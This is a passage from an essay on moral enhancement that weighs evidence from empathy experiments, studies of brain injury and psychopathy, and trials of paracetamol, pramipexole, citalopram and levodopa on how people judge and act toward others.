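The psychologist Paul Bloom might not regret a fall in empathy. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he uses the word to mean feeling what another person feels, and compares it to a spotlight that shows one person vividly and leaves everyone else in the dark. People empathise more readily with those who are nearby, attractive or similar to themselves, and with one named child than with thousands of anonymous ones. Bloom describes how, after the 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, strangers sent the fairly affluent town so many toys and other gifts that the donations became a burden. He prefers compassion, by which he means caring about others without sharing their feelings, and reasoning about what would help most.

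*Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995) provides some of the best evidence for this view. Participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on the waiting list of a charity for dying children. The researchers told some of them to stay objective and others to imagine how Sheri felt. All of them were then given what seemed to be a chance to move her to the front of the list, ahead of children who were needier or had waited longer. About a third of the objective listeners did so, compared with nearly three quarters of those who had imagined her feelings.

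In another of the team's experiments, people who favoured someone they felt empathy for agreed with the other participants that this was less fair. Empathy led them to act against their idea of justice without changing it. They resemble Douglas's biased judge, who knows that his reactions are unjustified. Such cases provide the strongest argument for dampening emotions. A drug that made a charity worker less moved by one child's story might help her do what she already thinks is right.

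### What would go missing

Empathy also gets people to help in the first place. Daniel Batson, the psychologist who led the waiting-list study, reports in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) that 35 years of experiments strongly support the idea that empathic concern makes people want to help for the other person's sake. In Hartmann's handgrip experiment, people who felt worse about the other person's shocks chose to help more often, though the correlation was only 0.22. A drug that weakens empathy does not strengthen the other reasons to help that Bloom can point to, such as duty and principle, and someone with little sense of duty may be left with no reason to help.

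Empathy for one person can also extend to others. In *Empathy and Attitudes*, Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997) found that getting people to feel empathy for a young woman with AIDS or a homeless man improved their attitudes to people with AIDS or to homeless people in general. This does not eliminate favouritism, because somebody still has to choose whose story people hear. But it suggests that the charity worker could be fairer without feeling less for anyone, by hearing from several families or following a rule that keeps her from reordering the list.

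Bloom's distinction between empathy and compassion is the biggest problem for his argument. The National Humanities Center's article counts compassion as a form of empathic concern, along with sympathy and tenderness, and calls it an emotion. Batson's team aroused empathic concern in the people who moved Sheri up the list. If the experiment discredits empathy, it also discredits at least part of what Bloom would replace it with. He can reply that reasoning would restrain compassion, but it might restrain empathy too.

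The Ohio psychologists measured empathic concern with a scale from the waiting-list study, on which people rate how sympathetic and compassionate they feel. Paracetamol lowered these ratings about as much as it lowered distress. So even if Bloom is right that people would be better off with less shared pain and more compassion, paracetamol seems to reduce both.

### Less partiality, the same concern

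Nobody has tested whether paracetamol makes people less partial. Suppose it halved a man's concern for everyone, and that he will drive someone to hospital only if his concern for them exceeds the trouble of the journey, which is 3. Before he takes the drug, his concern is 10 for his brother and 4 for a stranger, so he would drive either of them. Afterwards it is 5 and 2, so he would drive only his brother. The drug would make him behave more partially, because the people he cares about least would be the first to lose his help.

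Suppose he now manages a waiting list that includes both his brother and the stranger, and his wish to be fair has a strength of 5. Before taking the drug, he cares 6 points more about his brother, so he lets his brother jump the queue. Afterwards the difference is only 3 points, so he makes his brother wait his turn. The same drug could therefore improve a hospital administrator's decisions at work and make her a worse neighbour at home. This problem led Douglas to call for fine-tuning.

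A better drug would reduce the gap without reducing total concern. The nearest candidate may be pramipexole, which stimulates dopamine receptors and treats Parkinson's disease. Oroz Artigas, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancement in dopamine reduces generous behaviour in women*, gave 30 women pramipexole on one day and a placebo on another. The women divided up to €8 between themselves and other people, who ranged from the person closest to them (distance 1) to a stranger (distance 100). The researchers fitted each woman's choices to a curve:

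*share given* = *V* ÷ (1 + *k* × (*distance* − 1))

*V* is the share that goes to the closest person, and *k* measures how steeply generosity falls with distance. The average *V* was 75% on placebo and 72% on pramipexole, and the average *k* was 0.166 on placebo and 0.127 on pramipexole. These averages imply that the share for somebody at distance 20 rises from 18% to 21%. The total did not change significantly.

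Of the two changes an opponent of partiality would seem to want, only the fall in *V* was statistically significant (*p* = 0.034). The flatter curve was a trend (*p* = 0.061), so the firmer finding is that women gave less to the people they loved. *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine*, a later review, nevertheless describes the women as sharing more with distant people. Pramipexole also causes compulsive gambling in some patients, and there is no sign that it works by dampening an emotion.

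Studies of other dopamine drugs make the evidence less clear. The same review describes an experiment in which women on amisulpride also gave less to people close to them, although the drug blocks dopamine receptors and so might have the opposite effect. Men on amisulpride gave more. Tolcapone, another Parkinson's drug, led people to divide money more equally without changing how much they gave overall. That reduces partiality towards oneself, but it does not show that people became fairer between a friend and a stranger. *Toward a Unifying Account of Dopamine's Role in Cost-Benefit Decision Making* reports that levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, made people more selfish, and calls the social effects of these drugs difficult to interpret. Oxytocin may increase favouritism towards one's own group. No known drug reliably reduces partiality while leaving concern for others intact.

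### Moral side effects across a population

Two years before the first paracetamol study, Levy and colleagues, including Douglas, Savulescu and Terbeck, argued in *Are You Morally Modified?* (2014) that philosophers were worrying about the wrong drugs. They pointed out that millions of people already take medicines that may have unintended effects on their moral behaviour, and included painkillers among the drugs that researchers should investigate.

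In memory experiments, people on propranolol were more likely to say that a word had not appeared on an earlier list. A witness taking the drug for high blood pressure might therefore be less willing to identify a suspect. This could let a guilty person go free, but it could also protect an innocent one, since eyewitness testimony contributed to about 90% of the convictions that DNA evidence later overturned.

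Levy and colleagues accept that most known effects are small, but argue that they can add up across a population, as Persson and Savulescu say ordinary moral failings do. Suppose 60 million people take paracetamol in a week and, while it is active, each meets one person who needs help. If the drug lowered the chance of helping from 50% to 49%, 600,000 fewer people would get help that week.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to an effect in the opposite direction. If paracetamol raised the chance to 51%, 600,000 more people would get help, and the existing evidence cannot exclude such an increase. Most people take the drug for pain, but the Ohio students did not. A mother with a migraine may be far more patient with her children once the tablet works, even if it slightly blunts her sympathy. Levy and colleagues themselves say that a drug's moral effect depends on the condition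 it treats and on the user's character and circumstances.

To find out, researchers would need to give people in pain paracetamol or a placebo for as long as patients normally take it, and record what they do for others. They could add this measure to trials that drug companies and hospitals already run. But a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 49% in the share who help. Only national health records cover enough people to detect effects that small, and they include convictions and hospital visits, not whether somebody helped a stranger. They are also of little use for studying a drug that most people buy without a prescription.

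## Brain injury and psychopathy: moral conduct when emotion is weak

A paracetamol tablet's effects on emotion last a few hours and are hard to detect. Some people live with much weaker emotions for decades because of a brain injury or psychopathy. No ethics committee would let researchers cause such a lasting change, so these people provide the best evidence of how someone behaves when guilt or sympathy stays weak for years. Their behaviour also bears on the old disagreement about whether morality requires feeling. Hume would expect them to lose their motive for behaving well, while a follower of Kant could hope that reasoning would guide them instead.

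### Patient EVR

Until he was 35, the patient known as EVR was prudent in his private life and responsible at work. Surgeons then removed a brain tumour, leaving damage on both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead and near the midline. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, summarise what followed. EVR lost his job because he had become unreliable and disorganised. He went bankrupt in an unwise business venture, his long marriage ended, and he soon began a short relationship with a disreputable partner. Eventually he had to move in with his parents.

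The neuropsychologist Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who described the case in 1985, found that the patient had superior intelligence. He did so well on standard tests that he was suspected of faking his problems. Yet deciding where to eat could take him hours, because he would compare the menus and seating plans of several restaurants, drive to each one to see how busy it was, and still not choose. In later tests he could think of ways out of awkward social situations, predict their consequences, and reason about moral dilemmas as well as other people could. After listing the options, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

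Eslinger and Damasio called EVR's condition acquired sociopathy. The label seems harsh, because most of what he did wrong was foolish rather than wicked, and he was the main victim. But his family suffered too, and his case shows that a person can still reason about right and wrong after losing the ability to run a decent life.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio proposed that EVR could no longer feel which options were bad. Suppose a charming stranger asks a man to invest his savings. The man has lost money this way before. As he considers the offer, his ventromedial prefrontal cortex links it to the memory of that loss and partly revives the bodily state that went with it. His stomach sinks, and he turns the offer down before working through the figures. Damasio called these bodily signals somatic markers. Without them, all the options feel much the same, and a person can keep comparing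 them indefinitely.

Damasio's colleagues tested this with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. In the original version, two decks paid $100 a card but took back $1,250 in penalties over every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two paid $50 a card but took back only $250 over every ten, a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks, and their palms began to sweat just before they reached for a bad one. Patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing the bad decks and did not sweat beforehand.

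The main criticism is that sweating may not guide the choice. Damasio's team thought players could not consciously keep track of four decks, so they had to be guided by something else. In 2004, the psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players more closely and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. Their palms may sweat because they know they are about to take a risk. A year later, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks pay well at first, so players have to abandon an early preference. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the losses came sooner, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people.

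Schneider and Koenigs add that the hypothesis does not explain why these patients have false memories or are often angrier than before. If EVR's main problem was that he could not change course, his bankruptcy is weaker evidence of what happens when a drug dampens emotion.

### More willing to sacrifice, but not for selfish reasons

A better-controlled study, *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007), compared how three groups answered moral dilemmas: six people with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, twelve with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. All six people in the first group had normal mood and broadly normal intelligence, but they barely sweated at disturbing pictures. A psychologist used interviews and reports from relatives to rate their emotional functioning, and found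 five of them severely impaired in empathy, guilt and embarrassment.

The patients answered normally when the harm was indirect. For the 21 stories about harming someone directly, their odds of saying yes were 2.8 times those of healthy people and 3.3 times those of people with other brain damage. The whole difference came from 13 stories that divided the comparison groups or nearly did so, such as the one about smothering a baby to save other people. For those stories, the patients' odds were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If healthy people said yes 40% of the time, for example, patients would say yes 76% of the time.

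The other eight stories included one about abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. All six patients said no to all eight. The volunteers in Perkins's experiment, by contrast, became more willing to approve of selfish harm on lorazepam. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they had learned before the injury. In their view, the patients applied the rule against hurting people when it was the only relevant one, but lacked the emotion that makes most people refuse when it conflicted with a rule about saving as many lives as possible.

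With six patients, the exact odds are very uncertain, although Schneider and Koenigs cite two other studies with the same pattern. The patients were also answering "Would you do it?" rather than "Is it right?", so they may have been predicting their behaviour instead of judging it.

People injured in childhood do worse. The best-known case, J.P., had abnormal frontal lobes from birth. He had average intelligence, but he lied constantly, stole cars, got into fights and was expelled from school. Schneider and Koenigs also describe an experiment in which people with early damage approved of blatantly self-serving violence that people injured as adults rejected. Emotion may therefore matter more for learning moral rules than for remembering them. If so, an adult who takes a dampening drug for a month can rely on years of earlier learning that a ten-year-old who takes it for years may lack.

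### Forgiving the failed poisoner

Patients injured as adults still make some judgements that almost everyone would call mistaken. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) gave nine of these patients short stories to judge. In one kind of story, a woman puts what she believes is poison into a friend's coffee, but it is sugar. In another, she puts in what she believes is sugar, but it is poison. Participants rated her action from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

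The patients judged failed attempts to harm far more leniently than healthy people or people with other brain damage did. All nine rated them as more permissible than accidents, whereas the comparison groups tended to do the opposite. Their ratings of accidents, successful attempts and harmless acts were normal, so it is unlikely that they were just confused. They could also tell what the woman intended, because they still rated a failed poisoning as worse than an innocent cup of coffee.

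Young and colleagues think that these patients respond to events but not to things they have to imagine, such as another person's malice, so they have nothing to react to if nobody dies. The team did not measure emotion during the task, so this explanation is an inference from earlier research.

This leniency is a clearer deterioration than any change in answers to the footbridge dilemma. Kantians condemn the attempted murder because the woman intended to kill, and utilitarians should worry that she may buy real poison next time. If a judge like James took a drug with this effect, he might become fairer to black defendants but also give a would-be murderer a short sentence because the gun had jammed.

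### Less guilt and more anger

Results from the Ultimatum Game suggest that the effect of ventromedial damage is more complicated than a general loss of feeling. In the game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A purely calculating person would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low offers, apparently because the unfairness makes them angry.

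Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, had patients accept or reject offers from 22 proposers, each dividing $10. The patients rejected offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than either comparison group. If the injury simply dulled emotion, they should have accepted more readily than others. Koenigs and Tranel concluded that the patients could not control their reaction to being treated unfairly.

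Turning down a mean offer is not obviously wrong, since a person who cares about fairness might pay a dollar to punish greed. But concern for fairness doesn't fit how these patients treat other people. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients with Damage* uses an economic model to separate two reasons for disliking an unequal split. It can be written as:

*value* = own money − *α* × (how far behind the other player) − *β* × (how far ahead of the other player)

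*α* represents something like envy and *β* something like guilt. Suppose a woman is dividing $10 with someone and her *β* is 0.6. Keeping $8 is worth 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 to her, where 6 is the $6 gap between their shares, so she prefers an equal split, which is worth 5. If an injury lowers her *β* to 0.2, keeping $8 is worth 6.8 and she takes it. When somebody else offers her $2, accepting is worth 2 − 6*α* and rejecting is worth 0, so she rejects the offer if her *α* is above one third, however little guilt she feels. The injury can therefore make her keep more for herself without making her more willing to accept low offers. The six patients in the study gave less to anonymous partners and repaid less of what partners had entrusted to them.

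Anger may not fully explain the rejected offers. Schneider and Koenigs describe a later experiment in which the patients' extra rejections became less frequent when the money was more visible and immediate, which suggests that the patients may undervalue abstract, delayed rewards. But relatives and doctors describe many of these patients as irritable and easily frustrated in daily life, so poorly controlled anger remains a plausible partial explanation.

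This combination is a problem for anyone who hopes to reduce violence by dampening emotion. Guilt and sympathy hold people back from acting on anger, so a treatment that weakened all three equally might achieve nothing. One that weakened guilt and sympathy but not anger could make an aggressive man more dangerous. Surgeons who operate on the brain to reduce aggression have mostly aimed at other regions.

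The injury may not bother the person who has it. Among American veterans with head wounds from the Vietnam War, those with ventromedial damage had less depression and post-traumatic stress disorder than other veterans. In particular, they reported less sadness, guilt and worthlessness. Many people might therefore want a drug with the same effect, regardless of how it affected their conduct.

More recent research confirms that the injury reduces effort for other people. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* compared 25 patients who had this injury with 15 people who had brain damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Participants chose between resting and working to earn rewards, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for somebody else. The patients earned less for others and used less force when they did work for them. However, damage to the middle of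 the region made people less helpful, while damage towards its sides made them more helpful than people with damage elsewhere. A drug that spreads through the whole brain cannot target just one of these neighbouring areas.

### What people with psychopathy judge and do

Psychopathy usually appears early and has no single known cause. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* describes the usual diagnostic tool, Robert Hare's revised Psychopathy Checklist, which has 20 items, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and a cut-off score of 30. Some items concern emotion, such as lack of remorse, but others concern irresponsible or criminal behaviour. Because bad behaviour itself raises the score, people with high scores can be expected to behave badly, and their records do not prove that weak emotion is the reason.

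Small children usually think that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only if there is a rule against it. In 1995, the British psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths also distinguish between moral and conventional rules. He gave stories about breaking each kind of rule to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in secure hospitals. The psychopaths did not make the distinction. Blair concluded that without normal distress at other people's suffering, they had never learned what makes hitting different from talking in class.

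The psychopaths in Blair's study said that both hitting and talking would still be wrong even if the teacher allowed them. This is odd, because if they thought hitting, like talking, was wrong only because it broke a rule, they should have said that permission made both fine. Blair suspected that they wanted to convince the staff that they had reformed, which makes it hard to know what they really thought.

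Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to get round this problem in a 2012 study of 109 prisoners. They told the prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were moral violations and asked them to sort the list, so the prisoners couldn't call everything wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. *Psychopaths and blame* objects that knowing the number made the task easier, because an intelligent person can work out from other people's talk which acts they consider immoral. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' answers, and those with higher scores on the emotional items of the psychopathy checklist did somewhat worse. Blair's claim is therefore unconfirmed, but Aharoni's study doesn't show that psychopaths see moral rules as other people do.

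In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. Psychopathic offenders in their study had answered sacrificial dilemmas much as other people did. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) lists the study with 32 offenders and a correlation of 0.02 between psychopathy and utilitarian answers. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.37. Philosophers also disagree about the right answers to these dilemmas, so they are a strange test of whether someone knows right from wrong. The experiment also did not measure how much the offenders cared.

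Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants, covering both sacrificial dilemmas and tests of moral reasoning. The average correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so differences in psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in moral judgement. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that even 0.14 may be too high. For the dilemmas, they counted utilitarian answers as signs of a deficit, which utilitarians would dispute.

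In one study of prisoners with psychopathy, those with low anxiety were the most willing to approve of hands-on harm. This links psychopathy to the lorazepam experiments and fits Perkins's theory that anxiety holds people back from harming others.

The slogan also separates knowing from caring too sharply. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online experiment in which some Americans said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of what society considers wrong.

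Differences seem clearer in what people choose to do than in what they judge to be right. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites research in which people higher in psychopathy were more likely to say "I would do it" but not more likely to say "it is right". *Social economic decision-making and psychopathy*, a set of meta-analyses, links higher psychopathy to less cooperation in economic games. These results give Cima's conclusion some support, because they suggest that people can share most of the moral opinions of others and still treat them worse.

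But psychopathy may not be a good example of missing empathy. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* quotes a systematic review of 66 studies, published between 1980 and 2023, that found little evidence that people with high psychopathy checklist scores lack empathy. The studies left so many results unreported that a meta-analysis would have had to guess or omit about half of them. Researchers have also often compared psychopathy to ventromedial damage, but *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the brain research and found mostly no relationship between psychopathy and that part of the brain. EVR may therefore have little in common with a psychopathic career criminal, even though both have been called sociopaths.

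### Does a moral judgement move anyone by itself?

Motivational internalism is the view that moral judgements motivate people without help from emotion. If it is true, a drug that leaves a person's judgement intact should leave at least some of their moral motivation intact too. According to internalists, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to visit her sick uncle is at least slightly motivated to go. If she has no motivation to go, she doesn't really think she ought to. Externalists say that she can sincerely make this judgement without being motivated, because motivation comes from something else, such as affection or a wish to be good.

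In 2003, the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that patients like EVR show internalism to be false because they make moral judgements without the normal motivation to act on them. They judge the same things right and wrong as other people do, and they can explain why. But they often fail to act on what they say, and they do not sweat at things that upset others, which Roskies took as a sign that the motivation is missing. An internalist could instead claim that judgement motivates rational people, but Roskies thought this was too weak to be interesting if "rational" just means being moved by one's moral judgements.

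One reply is that the patients' moral judgements aren't genuine. A patient who says that stealing is wrong may only be reporting what other people call wrong, just as a colour-blind man can learn from others to call tomatoes red without seeing what they see. Roskies answered that the comparison fails because these patients learned moral words as healthy children with ordinary feelings. It would be strange if a tumour operation changed what a man meant by "wrong" but left all his other words intact.

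Later experiments weaken Roskies's case somewhat. When she wrote, the patients' moral judgement seemed normal. Since then, Koenigs's team has found that they answer some dilemmas differently, and Young's team has found that they excuse attempted murder, so they have lost at least part of their moral understanding along with the emotion. But most of their judgements are still normal, and those are enough for her argument if the patients aren't motivated to act on them.

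The lack of motivation is harder to establish. Sweating is a measure of arousal, and many people do the right thing without sweating. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett and the psychologist Cordelia Fine also objected that most of the evidence concerned hypothetical questions about other people. A patient who says in a clinic that people should keep their promises may not think "I must keep this one" when he has a promise to keep. If he does not make that judgement, his behaviour cannot show whether it would have motivated him. EVR's choices also damaged his own interests, which suggests a general problem with putting decisions into practice rather than a specific loss of moral motivation.

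So the patients do not refute internalism, but their cases are a good reason for anyone testing a drug not to rely on questionnaires. Whether EVR lacked motivation or failed to apply his principles at the right moment, his answers in the clinic did little to predict how he would live.

### Can concern for reasons replace empathy?

Kennett had already argued in 2002 that people can be moral without much empathy. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling, which researchers at the time often described as a lack of empathy. Yet autistic people do not resemble psychopaths, as they should if empathy were the source of morality, and many are unusually conscientious. In accounts Kennett cited, autistic people described using explicit rules and reasons to work out how to treat others properly. She concluded that they were moved by a concern to do what there is reason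 to do, which is close to Kant's idea of duty. In her view, psychopaths lack that concern, and this explains their conduct better than their lack of empathy does.

"Empathy" covers two abilities, understanding what other people think and feel, and caring about their feelings. In 2010, Alice Jones and colleagues compared boys with autism and boys with psychopathic tendencies. The autistic boys had trouble working out what other people were thinking, but they cared about other people's feelings about as much as ordinary boys did. The boys with psychopathic tendencies understood others well but cared less. An autistic woman who misses the signs that her friend is upset may be very distressed once somebody tells her. She needs reasoning to find out what her friend feels, but she already cares, so her case doesn't show that a person who lost some sympathy to a dampening drug could keep behaving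 well out of principle.

The philosopher Victoria McGeer suspects that even the concern for reasons involves emotion. She suggests that autistic people's commitment to rules may come from a strongly felt need for order. If so, a drug that dampened emotion in general could weaken both sympathy and the sense of duty that was supposed to replace it. Although autism shows that people can behave well without reading others easily, it isn't evidence that they can behave well without caring.

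### How far the comparison goes

Most differences between a pill and a brain injury make the pill look safer. Its effects are weaker, they wear off, and the person taking it can stop if a friend complains. Tumours, burst blood vessels and head wounds destroy tissue, often well beyond the region being studied. They can affect memory and planning as well as emotion, so some of EVR's failures may have had nothing to do with what he felt. Patients like him may not even feel less overall. One study that Schneider and Koenigs cite found that they responded normally when researchers tried to change their mood, and that they had more negative feelings in general.

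The samples are also small and unusual. All the patients in Koenigs's and Young's experiments had weak social emotions, so the results do not show how someone with the same injury but an intact sense of guilt would answer. Many of the experiments come from the University of Iowa, and the same few patients may have taken part in several of them. Studies of psychopathy also have selection problems. Some test prisoners, who have been caught breaking the law, while others give questionnaires to students, few of whom would meet the diagnostic cut-off for psychopathy.

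The age at which emotion weakens also matters. J.P. never had a normal childhood to learn from, and most people with psychopathy seem to have been different from an early age. A healthy adult who takes a tranquilliser has decades of habits, promises and friendships that guide his conduct even when he feels little. Someone who takes a dampening drug every day for twenty years falls somewhere between that adult and EVR, and the injury cases cannot show how close to EVR he would end up.

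## Citalopram and oxytocin: strengthening the reluctance to harm

The injury cases suggest that people treat others worse when their guilt and sympathy are weak. If so, a drug that strengthened those feelings might do more good than one that dampens an emotion. Researchers have tested the antidepressant citalopram and the hormone oxytocin for this effect. Douglas's argument doesn't depend on these drugs failing, because a person can need less of one emotion and more of another. But if they worked, people who wanted to behave better would have an alternative to dampening, probably with less risk of becoming callous.

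Citalopram is an SSRI, a drug that blocks nerve cells from reabsorbing the chemical messenger serotonin after they release it, so the serotonin acts for longer. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) cites a meta-analysis of 175 samples that linked lower serotonin to more aggression, although the results varied widely for unexplained reasons.

### Fewer sacrifices and fewer refusals

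In 2010, the Cambridge neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues tested whether raising serotonin would make people more reluctant to harm others. Their volunteers took citalopram, atomoxetine and a placebo on separate occasions. Atomoxetine raises noradrenaline instead of serotonin, which let the researchers check whether a similar drug would have the same effect. The study had 24 volunteers, according to NEJM's summary.

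Volunteers were less willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several when they took citalopram than when they took atomoxetine or a placebo. Their answers about indirect harm did not change. Almost all of the effect came from volunteers who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire. This last finding needs more support than the main one because splitting the 24 volunteers in two left only about a dozen in each group.

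The volunteers also played the Ultimatum Game, in which rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. Citalopram made them reject fewer unfair offers, although they still judged the offers to be unfair. In an earlier experiment, people rejected more unfair offers after Crockett's team lowered their serotonin by depriving them of tryptophan, which the body uses to make it. Patients with ventromedial damage approve of more hands-on harm and reject more unfair offers, the opposite of citalopram's effects.

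Crockett and her colleagues explained both results by a greater reluctance to harm others. Rejecting an offer takes money from the proposer, so a person who dislikes hurting others should do it less. This is plausible, but accepting a stingy offer is not clearly better behaviour, since rejecting it punishes greed.

The University of Cambridge's *Antidepressants can alter people's moral judgement* announced that the drugs reduce aggressive behaviour, but the behaviour closest to aggression in this experiment was refusing a few pounds.

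The result for the dilemmas might also have little to do with concern for the victim. Siegel and Crockett think serotonin may make people hold back when something looks unpleasant. They describe another experiment, without a drug, in which people in a bad mood were more likely to answer "no" both when asked whether pushing the man was permissible and when asked whether *not* pushing him was permissible. If citalopram has a similar effect, people who took it could have rejected pushing the man because they were more inclined to say no to whatever the question proposed.

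### The price of a shock

Crockett's next experiment addressed this problem by replacing imaginary deaths with real pain. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), two participants came to the laboratory at different times and never met. The researchers adjusted an electric shock until each person found it mildly painful but tolerable. One participant, the decider, then made 172 choices between a smaller sum of money with fewer shocks and a larger sum with more. The decider would always get the money, but the shocks would go to the decider in half the choices and to the other participant in the other half. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the researchers carried it out.

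The team fitted each decider's choices to a model of how much that person valued switching from one option to the other. Leaving out one complication, the model is:

*ΔV* = (1 − *κ*) × *Δm* − *κ* × *Δs*

*Δm* is the extra money, *Δs* is the number of extra shocks, and *κ* (kappa) measures harm aversion on a scale from 0 to 1. A person with a *κ* of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a penny. Each person has one *κ* for their own shocks and another for the stranger's. Because people usually mind losing a pound more than they enjoy gaining one (loss aversion), the full model gives extra weight to lost money and added shocks.

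The equation implies a price for each shock. At that price, the decider does not care which option they get, so *ΔV* is zero:

(1 − *κ*) × *Δm* = *κ* × *Δs*

*price of one shock* = *Δm* ÷ *Δs* = *κ* ÷ (1 − *κ*)

The price is in the model's unit of money. At a *κ* of 0.5, a shock costs one unit, and at 0.75 it costs three.

Of the 89 people in the citalopram experiment, 43 took a single 30 mg dose and 46 took a placebo. The table shows the average prices and the approximate *κ* each implies if the unit is a pound.

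| | Placebo | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| Shock to oneself | 35p (*κ* = 0.26) | 60p (*κ* = 0.38) |
| Shock to a stranger | 44p (*κ* = 0.31) | 73p (*κ* = 0.42) |

Suppose a decider is offered an extra £6 to give the stranger ten more shocks. Someone who requires at least 44p per shock will accept, because ten shocks come to £4.40. Someone who requires at least 73p will refuse, because they come to £7.30. Over the whole experiment, people on citalopram chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves than people on placebo.

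Crockett and colleagues write that the drug nearly doubled the price, which somewhat overstates increases of 66% for the stranger's shocks and 71% for people's own. The effect on harm aversion towards the stranger was medium-sized, with a *d* of about 0.5. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.9, so the true effect could be negligible.

The design makes it unlikely that citalopram simply made people slower to act. In half the choices, the decider had to press a key to get more money and more shocks, and in the other half to get less of both. Someone who was only slower to press keys would have chosen fewer shocks in the first kind of choice but more in the second. The team found that a change in impulsiveness could not explain the effect. Citalopram also left people's pain thresholds and loss aversion unchanged.

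Of the drugs considered so far, citalopram produced the clearest improvement in laboratory choices. People taking it gave up real money to avoid hurting an unwilling stranger, and hardly any moral theory supports hurting such a person for a small sum.

But citalopram seems to have made people more cautious about pain in general, rather than more concerned for the stranger in particular. Harm aversion rose by about 0.12 on the *κ* scale both for shocks to themselves and for shocks to the stranger. Special concern for others should have raised it more for the stranger's shocks. The stranger was just as well off, but the same caution might also lead someone to put off going to the dentist. A nurse might become slower to change a burned child's dressing, which hurts but prevents an infection.

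It is also unclear whether the drug strengthened an emotion. The volunteers rated their feelings on 16 scales. Those on citalopram felt somewhat more feeble, troubled and incompetent, but none of these differences was significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. "Harm aversion" here is the price a person puts on pain, and the experiment does not show whether dread, sympathy or something unemotional determines that price.

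A parallel experiment tested the dopamine drug levodopa on 86 people. On placebo, people in both experiments put a higher price on the stranger's pain than on their own, by about 10p a shock on average. On levodopa this preference disappeared, and people chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than people on placebo did. However, levodopa did not significantly change either *κ* considered separately, and the two drugs' effects on the preference did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.152), so citalopram may also affect it, but to a lesser degree.

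### Would less serotonin be better?

John Harris and the bioethicist Sarah Chan thought the 2010 results showed the opposite of an enhancement. *Normal Human Variation* (Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) quotes them as saying that serotonin impairs moral judgement by "subjugating it to emotional instinct". Harris and Chan also thought a stronger aversion to harming people could have bad results. Their example was Jasper Schuringa, who overpowered a terrorist on Flight 253 while other passengers stayed in their seats. They doubted he would have done so if he had been averse to hurting people.

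Kahane and Savulescu answer that everybody's brain already contains serotonin. If more of it makes moral judgement too emotional, then less of it should make judgement better, and researchers can already lower it by depriving people of tryptophan. So Harris and Chan's argument supports lowering serotonin, not leaving it alone. To object to any change, they would have to show that the present level is the best one. Kahane and Savulescu think it very unlikely that it is, because evolution selects for reproduction, not goodness, and because levels differ between people.

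Diet may also affect serotonin levels. Domesticated chickpeas contain more tryptophan than wild ones, and some researchers have suggested that farmers thousands of years ago chose them partly for their effects on mood and behaviour, though this is speculative.

The reply works against anyone who thinks biomedical changes to moral judgement must be bad, but it is much less useful to someone deciding whether to take a pill. A driver without a gauge may be sure her tyre pressure is not exactly right, but this gives her no reason to let air out or pump more in. Lowering serotonin also made people more ready to retaliate in the Ultimatum Game, which seems undesirable in a moral enhancer unless unfair offers deserve more punishment than they get.

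Kahane and Savulescu point out that the other passengers on Schuringa's flight held back because they were frightened, not because they thought it would be wrong to tackle a terrorist. They add that citalopram had affected only people high in empathy, and nobody knows whether Schuringa was one of them. This was a fair answer in 2013, but the shock experiment two years later makes it weaker. Citalopram also raised the amount people would pay to avoid pain themselves, and a passenger who is more anxious to avoid being hurt may well stay in his seat. Mild shocks in a London laboratory are very different from a fight on an aeroplane, though, so this is only a reason for concern.

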